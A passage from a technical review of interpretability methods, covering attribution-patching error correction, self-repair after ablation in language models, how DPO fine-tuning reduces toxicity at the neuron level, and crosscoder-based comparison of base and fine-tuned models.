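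Exact patches of a few components can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patched a sample of components, took the median error and added it to the estimates for the rest. They also used exact patches for the components with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this combination lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only for exact patches. A corrected estimate can still have the wrong sign if the component's own error differs from the median.

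### What a better estimate can't settle

Even an accurate gradient estimate depends on the metric and on the prompt that supplies the new activation, just as the patch it approximates does. It also covers one component at a time, so adding up the estimates for several components leaves out their interactions.

The sign can also depend on the direction of patching. A gradient from the clean run estimates the effect of noising, and one from the corrupted run estimates the effect of denoising. In GPT-2 Small, these effects have opposite signs for head 9.6, so even perfect estimates of them would differ in sign.

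## After an ablation, do other components react or were they already opposing?

The evidence so far suggests that both happen. When researchers ablate a component, later components often contribute more to the answer, so the output falls by less than the ablated component had contributed. This partial recovery is called self-repair. Some of it comes from components that had been opposing the ablated one and now have less to oppose, and some may come from components that take over its function.

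Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the ablated component's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and judging the head by ablation makes it look less than half as important as judging it by its direct effect.

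The missing 0.3 could come from a later component whose contribution rose from 0 to 0.3, which means that it started to support the answer. It could also come from one whose contribution rose from −0.3 to 0, which means that it stopped opposing the answer. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy networks. In both, an early component passes on the input u, and the output is the sum of what the early and later components write:

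| Later component | Output before ablation | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Erases whatever the early component writes | u − u = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Writes u only if the early component doesn't | u + 0 = u | 0 + u = u |

In both networks, the ablation leaves the output unchanged and the later component's contribution rises by u. To distinguish the networks, we have to measure that component's contribution before the ablation.

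### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In their study of indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads of GPT-2 Small. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, then began to promote the right name, and the negative name movers suppressed it less.

Backup heads are hard to find while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the 141 heads of GPT-2 Small other than three name movers and checks where eight known backup heads appear. A random order would score 0.5 on average, and a ranking that put all eight first would score 1. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone in the intact model scored 0.60. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three name movers were removed scored 0.94. This growth helps identify backup heads, but it doesn't show whether they react to the ablation or were already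 opposing the name movers, because an effect can grow from zero or from below zero.

In the experiments on factual prompts described earlier, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a Chinchilla model, one at a time. They found two responses:

- A later attention layer contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.
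- Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less.

For middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention did more of the repair after ablations of early layers, while after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the repair came from MLPs erasing less.

The response was also roughly proportional to the direct effect that the ablation removed. At layer 23, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. But this proportionality doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because the later component's contribution rises by exactly u in both toy networks.

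Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

### Normalization and neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary text in several model families. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

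Part of the recovery comes from the final normalization and requires no response from any other head or neuron, because ablating a head often shrinks the stream and with it the divisor. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other component changes, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the answer's logit is 20, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.4 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.11. The 2% change in the divisor applies to the whole logit, so it offsets most of the effect of removing the head.

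Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. The normalization divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, which they treat as a rough indication. They limited each token's share to between 0% and 100%, so tokens on which normalization made the loss worse couldn't lower the average.

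Another part of the recovery comes from later neurons that partly cancel the head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit then falls by only 0.3, and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often produced much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

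These neurons varied from text to text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The amount of self-repair for the same head also varied widely, from very little to more than the head had contributed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

They also proposed how heads could take over from one another. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one to do it may produce a signal that keeps the others from doing it too. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head would do the task. In support of this, they found that backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text, and do so on IOI if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads with basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token,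 don't seem to have such replacements.

### Every replacement value is a dose

Ahmad and colleagues, in a preprint from October 2026, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. In their view, the later components were already responding to the ablated one, and the ablation only reveals that response. An ordinary ablation compares just two states of the model, so it can't distinguish a component that responds gradually from one that switches on. To tell them apart, they change the activation in steps.

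As described earlier, they measure a unit's activation from the midpoint, m, between its values on a matching true and false statement. If Δ is its activation on the other prompt in the pair, the partner, minus its activation on the current one, then replacing the activation with any value v is a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

If the activation is 4 on the current prompt and 2 on its partner, m is 3 and Δ is −2:

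| Replacement value v | Dose λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | The activation doesn't change |
| 3 | 0 | The difference between true and false is gone |
| 2 | −1 | The activation is fully reversed |
| 0 | −3 | The activation goes well past full reversal |

Zero ablation pushes this unit three times as far from the midpoint as the partner prompt does, in the same direction, rather than neutralizing it. On the partner prompt, Δ is 2, so zero ablation is a dose of +3 and exaggerates the original signal. The same ablation can therefore have opposite effects on two prompts.

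If the dataset is balanced, mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not on every pair. If a pair's activations are 3.1 and 2.9 and the dataset mean is 3.5, the dose on the first prompt is 5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. Resample ablation from a balanced set of similar prompts gives a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which prompt supplies the value.

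Intermediate doses can separate two components that look identical in an ordinary ablation. In this invented example, both contributions rise by 2 between the clean run and full reversal:

| Dose | Component that responds gradually | Component that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 2 |

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four chat models, with up to nine billion parameters, that judged whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers called these neurons the core and set them to different levels.

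At each dose, they measured what a later unit contributed by replacing its activation with its value on the partner prompt, taken from a run with the matching dose. The contribution is how far the right verdict's lead falls. They then fitted a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here, *own* is the unit's contribution when the core is at its midpoint, and γ is the effect of the core's signal on that contribution. As the core's signal weakens, a unit with a negative γ (a **counterweight**) contributes more, and a unit with a positive γ (a **relay**) contributes less.

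One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.79 and a γ of −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the clean run, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal. This neuron opposes the right verdict throughout, but less strongly as the reversal increases.

In Gemma-2-9B, the contribution of another counterweight neuron on true statements went from −1.42 in the clean run to 0.47 at full reversal. At full reversal the core supports the wrong verdict, so a neuron that still opposes the core now supports the right one. The change of sign therefore doesn't have to mean that the neuron has taken on a new role.

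Of the 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at 0.5 and −0.5, where the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sharp switch in most of these units. However, a curve through the same three points predicted the new values better, so the response is smooth and nearly but not exactly linear.

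The same units also responded in the base models, before instruction tuning. The weights partly predicted the strength of the response. Units whose input weights aligned better with the core's write vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the rise in the three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30% because the two studies used different interventions. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in values from the opposite kind of statement, which doesn't shrink the stream as deleting a head does. They recommend holding the normalization divisor fixed in studies that delete components.

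### The same test on IOI

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, using name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the line, all as counterweights. Five of the seven were backup name movers, so the researchers concluded that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a response already present in the clean model.

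The strongest evidence comes from head 10.7. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next one, as we would expect from a copy suppression head, which suppresses whatever the name movers promote. The slopes of the five backup heads were between −0.02 and −0.13. The results depended heavily on the clean run. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer had a reliable slope, and one head that the core can't affect appeared to have one.

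A later component can also respond indirectly, through another component. The contribution of head 11.10, the other negative name mover, first fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers also set head 10.7 to its value on the partner prompt, head 11.10's response became nearly linear. The curvature had come from head 10.7, which was responding to the core.

### Is a negative slope the same as opposition?

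A counterweight can be neutral in the clean run or even support the answer. One neuron in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so on average it contributes almost nothing in the clean run and about 0.1 when the core is at its midpoint. In an ordinary ablation, this neuron would look like a backup that had just switched on. Another Mistral unit, also a counterweight, supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the clean run and by 0.30 at the midpoint.

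We can describe the first neuron either as supporting the answer but normally suppressed by the core, or as gradually taking over when the core weakens. The straight line fits both descriptions. Ahmad and colleagues have shown that most of these units respond to small changes in the core, not only to its complete removal. This does not show that they were all opposing the answer beforehand.

The line also holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond full reversal, most responses level off. Many zero ablations fall outside this range, as in the example with a dose of −3, so we can't use the line to predict how much self-repair they will cause.

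The sample includes only units with readable labels for truth or falsity, so it would miss any backup unit without such a label, and the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. The paper acknowledges that its results don't rule out units that activate only after an ablation. Apart from IOI, the evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and other groups will need to repeat the experiments on different tasks.

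### Measuring each source of recovery

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, provide separate evidence on the question, although they didn't set out to test the dose account. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and divided the self-repair into three parts. After they ablated ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the recovery in the logit difference was 0.97:

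| Source | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Copy-suppression heads that suppress less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Final normalization | 0.14 |

In the clean run, the copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by 0.41. Most of that opposition ended after the ablation, which accounts for a third of the recovery. The researchers call the second part of the recovery the backup response, but it may not all be new support, because it sums changes in many components, some of which may also have been opposing the answer before the ablation.

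Self-repair can occur when a head is damaged but not removed. In Pythia-410M, the researchers stored the weights of ten of these heads at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. This fits a gradual response better than one that starts only when a head is gone.

Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens when later heads can't respond. They ablated name-retrieving heads in Pythia models of different sizes, then held selected later heads at their clean outputs. A negative number in the table means that the logit difference rose:

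| Model | Contribution removed | Fall with all later heads free to respond | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and copy-suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the two smaller models, removing heads that supported the right name lowered the score by about as much as those heads had contributed, provided the later heads were held fixed. When the later heads were free to change, the same ablation slightly improved the score. From that result alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the removed heads had been working against the answer.

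Most of the recovery in these two models disappeared only when the copy-suppression heads were held fixed too, so it came mainly from those heads no longer lowering the logit difference. In Pythia-12B, holding the backup heads fixed reduced the recovery more. The copy-suppression heads in that model lowered the logit difference by only 0.2 in the clean run, compared with 1.1 in Pythia-410M, so less could be recovered when they stopped.

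The backup heads' response to a full ablation seems to depend on changes in other components between them and the ablated heads. When the researchers removed the ablated heads' output only from the input to selected backup heads, those backup heads barely responded.

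## After fine-tuning, is a behaviour weakened or its opposite strengthened?

Fine-tuning can both weaken a behaviour and strengthen its opposite. In the best-studied case, preference training makes language models write less toxic text. Some neurons add less to the model's toxicity and others subtract more from it, but counting the neurons that became "more active" doesn't separate these two changes. Researchers study such changes by running the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, then copying activations or weights from one version into the other to test which differences matter.

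### Changed weights or a changed input

A neuron's activation depends on its own input weights and on the residual stream it reads, and fine-tuning can change both. Suppose a neuron multiplies one input by one weight. Fine-tuning lowers the weight from 2 to 1.5, and changes in earlier layers lower the input from 3 to 2:

| Weight | Input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6 |
| New | Old | 4.5 |
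| Old | New | 4 |
| New | New | 3 |

The new weight alone lowers the activation by 1.5 and the new input alone lowers it by 2. Together they lower it by 3, not 3.5, because the drop in the input matters less once the weight is smaller.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, separate these causes with two interventions on a fixed input. Weight patching copies one component's fine-tuned weights into the base model, the version before fine-tuning. Cross-model activation patching copies the component's activation instead. Both use the same measure:

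share restored = (patched base model − base model) / (fine-tuned model − base model)

Each term measures how closely the residual stream at one position points along a direction for following instructions. If copying the activation restores much of the gap but copying the weights restores little, the component is mostly passing on a change from earlier layers.

Sun and colleagues trace instruction following from components in early layers, whose own weights account for the change, through attention heads in the middle layers to later components that produce the response. For a neuron, their method copies the input weights and the write vector together, so it doesn't show which of the two mattered. Copying one component at a time can also miss components that only work in combination, as with the AND gates described earlier.

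### A few toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected, and increases this margin:

margin = log(new probability / old probability) of the preferred text − the same quantity for the rejected text

The margin grows if the preferred text becomes more likely or the rejected text less likely. The training objective therefore does not determine whether the model weakens a behaviour or strengthens its opposite.

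The researchers trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from GPT-2 Medium's last-layer residual stream. The classifier's weights give a toxicity direction, and the neurons whose write vectors align most closely with this direction promote swearwords and insults. After DPO training on pairs of clean and toxic continuations, the model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

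The weights of the toxic neurons had hardly changed, but their mean activations had fallen. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after fine-tuning was above 0.99, as it was for every other parameter. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates these neurons.

Someone who compared only the weights would also have predicted the wrong direction for that shift. The shift came from the layers just before the toxic neuron examined, where most write vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the shift in the stream. But most neurons had slightly negative activations, which reverse the change. If a write vector moves by −0.02 along some direction and the activation is −0.1, the stream moves by +0.002 along that direction.

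To test their explanation, the researchers multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-trained model. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, so these neurons can still make the model write toxic text. The test doesn't establish that their lower activations caused the drop in toxicity, because multiplying the weights by ten may raise the activations far more than DPO lowered them.

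The fall in activation could also result partly from the cleaner text, since the researchers averaged activations over 20 tokens that each version had generated itself. Running both versions on the same text would remove any such effect.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation in four models. (Lee is one of the co-authors.) In each original model, they took the 256 neurons most aligned with the toxicity direction and set their activations to the averages they have after DPO. If quieting these neurons is how DPO works, this patch should reproduce most of its effect. It reproduced only a small part:

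| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With toxic neurons patched | After DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Under a stricter definition, which required a toxic word among a neuron's ten most promoted tokens, the figure was 19.7% in GPT-2 Medium and less than 2% in the other three models. The original explanation therefore accounts for part of the effect in GPT-2 Medium, the model it was based on, and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma.

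These shares come from patching in one direction. Patching in the other direction, by restoring the toxic neurons' old activations in the DPO-trained model, could give different shares if the neurons' effect depends on the rest of the network.

### Four groups of neurons

Yang and colleagues measured every neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, contributed less afterwards, and the rest contributed more. In each layer, the increases and decreases largely cancelled, leaving a small net reduction.

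They divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups. The first letter of each label shows whether the write vector points towards toxicity (T) or away from it (A), and the second shows whether the activation before DPO was positive (P) or negative (N). The table applies the sign rules for activations and write vectors to made-up values, in which the activation starts at 2 or −2 and changes by 0.5, and the write vector's projection on the toxicity direction is 1 or −1.

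| Group | Activation | Signed change | Magnitude | Contribution to toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 2 → 1.5 | Falls | Shrinks | 2 → 1.5 |
| TN | −2 → −2.5 | Falls | Grows | −2 → −2.5 |
| AP | 2 → 2.5 | Rises | Grows | −2 → −2.5 |
| AN | −2 → −1.5 | Rises | Shrinks | 2 → 1.5 |

Which neurons became less active depends on how activity is measured. Signed activation fell in the TP and TN neurons, and magnitude fell in the TP and AN neurons. Contribution to toxicity fell in all four groups, each of which now adds less to toxicity or subtracts more from it.

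The paper describes the rising activations of both A groups as promoting "anti-toxicity". That fits the AP neurons, which already reduced toxicity before DPO and now reduce it more, but the AN neurons added to toxicity before DPO and now add less.

The TN neurons' write vectors point towards toxicity, but these neurons already subtracted from it before DPO and now subtract more. Judged by contribution, DPO weakened the push towards toxicity in the TP and AN neurons and strengthened the opposition to it in the TN and AP neurons.

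### Patching one group at a time

Yang and colleagues tested the groups by setting their activations in the original model, one group after another, to their post-DPO averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity fell at each step. F1 measures how much the model's continuation of a Wikipedia sentence overlaps in tokens with the real continuation, so higher is better.

| Groups patched in Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity | Share of DPO's reduction | F1 |
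|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0% | 0.225 |
| TP | 0.488 | 3% | 0.223 |
| TP and AN | 0.465 | 12% | 0.221 |
| TP, AN and TN | 0.391 | 41% | 0.208 |
| All four | 0.278 | 85% | 0.207 |
| None, after DPO | 0.241 | 100% | 0.221 |

The first two groups in this order are those whose push towards toxicity weakened, and the last two are those whose opposition grew. We can therefore ask how far the weakening alone goes in each model:

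| Model | TP and AN patched | All four patched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 98% | 121% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 117% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 85% |

In GPT-2 Medium, weakening the push towards toxicity was enough to reproduce almost all of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama, most of the reduction appeared only when the researchers also included the neurons that opposed toxicity more strongly after fine-tuning.

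However, the paper reports only one patching order. Each group's effect depends on which groups are already patched, so TN and AP might look less important in Llama if they were patched first. The effects are not additive, since patching all of the roughly 61,000 neurons in Llama's TP group lowered toxicity no more than patching the 256 toxic neurons did.

Some shares exceed 100% because patching the four groups leaves out the neurons that contribute more to toxicity after DPO. Patching those neurons instead raised toxicity in all four models, for example from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama. Patching the four groups therefore reproduces the changes that reduce toxicity but not the ones that partly offset them. Circuits can outperform the full model for the same reason, when they leave out components that hurt its performance.

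### Problems with the evidence

Across the four groups, activations fall in the neurons that write towards toxicity and rise in those that write away from it. This pattern follows from how the researchers chose the neurons, so it is not evidence of a coordinated response. They kept only neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. Because the write vectors hardly changed, that contribution could fall only if activation fell in a neuron that writes towards toxicity or rose in one that writes away from it.

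Across all neurons, the paper found almost no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between the change in a neuron's activation and its alignment with the toxicity direction, and it describes the changes as largely random. Random changes would lower the contribution of about half the neurons, and sorting those neurons would still produce four groups. In Llama, each group contains 24% to 26% of the selected neurons, about as expected if alignment, sign and change were unrelated.

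A slight imbalance across hundreds of thousands of neurons can still add up to a real reduction. Patching the two halves had opposite effects, which also suggests that the toxicity direction matters to the output. It is still uncertain whether DPO acts on four distinct groups of neurons. A useful control would be to sort the neurons by an unrelated direction, patch those whose contribution fell, and check whether toxicity falls as much.

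Patching with averages is another weakness. Each patched neuron gets the same value for every prompt and token, so the patch also removes the variation in its activation. Some of the fall in toxicity may come from losing this variation, and setting the same neurons to their averages from before DPO would show how much. The averages may also exaggerate the role of the 256 toxic neurons, since a constant removes any sharp rises in activation around toxic words, and these rises may still occur after DPO.

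Patching all four groups could have lowered toxicity partly by making the text worse in general. It lowered F1 in every model, including from 0.193 to 0.170 in GPT-2 Medium and from 0.225 to 0.207 in Llama, while DPO itself left F1 nearly unchanged. The damage was limited, since perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, didn't get worse.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues avoided choosing neurons with hindsight by using only the direction of the write vector and the sign of the original activation. They changed activations by 1% in just over half of the neurons, making TP and AN activations smaller in magnitude and TN and AP activations larger. In Llama, this lowered toxicity to 0.241, the same score as DPO, though F1 fell to 0.196. Many small changes can therefore reduce toxicity if they all push in the same direction. This doesn't establish that DPO works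 like that, since about half of its changes push in the opposite direction.

All these results also rely on a single direction for toxicity. In GPT-2 Medium, the researchers tried three directions, roughly for strong swearwords, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of write vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from another, so a neuron can belong to a "toxic" group for one kind of toxicity and an "anti-toxic" group for another.

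### Features that seem to appear or vanish

Comparing individual neurons works only if researchers know which direction to look for. A crosscoder searches more broadly by extending a sparse autoencoder to two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text as input and gives each feature one shared activation and two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. If a feature's direction has length zero in the base model, fine-tuning may have created the feature.

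Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong. They compared base models with versions fine-tuned for chat, using an established measure:

relative length = ½ × (1 + (length in chat model − length in base model) / the longer of the two)

A value of 1 means that only the chat model uses the direction, 0 means that only the base model does, and 0.5 means that the lengths are equal. The researchers call a feature "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9. A feature with a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a value of 0.95, so it counts as chat-only.

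The usual training method adds an L1 penalty, which grows with a feature's activation and with the length of both its directions. If a concept is weaker in the base model, the penalty may shrink its base direction to zero even though the concept is present there. A feature that fine-tuning only strengthened would then look new.

The other error splits one shared concept into two features. Suppose the concept has an activation of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. A single shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2, so training does not favour the shared feature. A researcher would see one feature vanish and another appear, although both models contain the same concept.

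To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a chat-only feature and find the multiple, β, of its chat direction and activation that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide:

ratio = β for the base model / β for the chat model

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. In a simplified case, β is the strength of the concept in a model multiplied by how often the concept is present when the feature is active. If the concept is always present in the chat model, but is present only 60% of the time and at half the strength in the base model, the ratio is 0.3. To identify which error occurred, the fit is repeated on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and on the part that it reconstructed with other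 features.

They also tested BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalizing their lengths. A shared feature then takes up one place within that limit instead of two. In the table, a feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: features found only after fine-tuning | L1: false | BatchTopK: features found only after fine-tuning | BatchTopK: false |
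|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK found no features to label in the medical and reasoning models, so these rows can't be used to judge how accurate its labels are. They do suggest that the fine-tuning created few, if any, new features that a crosscoder could find.

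An intervention supports the BatchTopK labels. The researchers added features to Gemma's base activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. They tested the 3,176 features with the highest relative length. Near the start of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by relative length did not identify the features that reduced the gap most, but ranking by latent scaling did.

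Even a feature that passes these tests may not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that now responds to different inputs. Their L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of features with nearly the same direction, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only. In 60% of these pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed when the model uses a concept, without making the concept stronger or weaker overall.

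Crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that existing versions aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle shifts that narrow fine-tuning causes. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that modelling the difference between the two activations directly may work better for finding hidden triggers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models with different architectures, which have no matching neurons, by training crosscoders on matched tokens and checking relevant features by steering. It first rescales the activations so that both models count about equally, so it can't detect a general rise in activation size.

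### Copying activations between models

Cross-model patching can show whether a difference in activations improves performance. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) used it to study entity tracking, or keeping track of facts about the things a text mentions. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B did this better than the original, using the same mechanism with some additional components. The researchers ran the original and a fine-tuned model on the same input and copied attention head outputs from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the outputs of one group, the value fetcher heads, was enough to raise the original model to the fine-tuned models' performance.

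This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. It doesn't establish that the value fetcher heads themselves improved, because their copied outputs include the effects of every change in earlier layers. Copying only the heads' weights, as in weight patching, would help distinguish changes in the heads from changes in earlier layers.

A visible change along a meaningful direction is weak evidence that the change produced the new behaviour. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a Fourier plane, a pair of directions that can represent values as positions on a circle, into the base model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the coordinates along a small set of directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%. With 16 such directions, the patched model reached 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned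 model's performance.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) examines whether changes in late layers depend on changes in earlier ones. It measures the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones, first with the base model's early layers and then with the fine-tuned early layers. For example, if the replacement raises a score by 2 with the base early layers and by 10 with the fine-tuned ones, the difference of 8 is an interaction, like the one between noising and denoising but with two models in place of two prompts.

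If the fine-tuned model's late layers lower the score when they follow the base model's early layers, they don't necessarily work against the behaviour. Fine-tuning adapted them to a different residual stream, and the combination may put the network in a state that neither model normally reaches. Testing the base model's late layers after the fine-tuned early layers would help to show whether this mismatch lowered the score.
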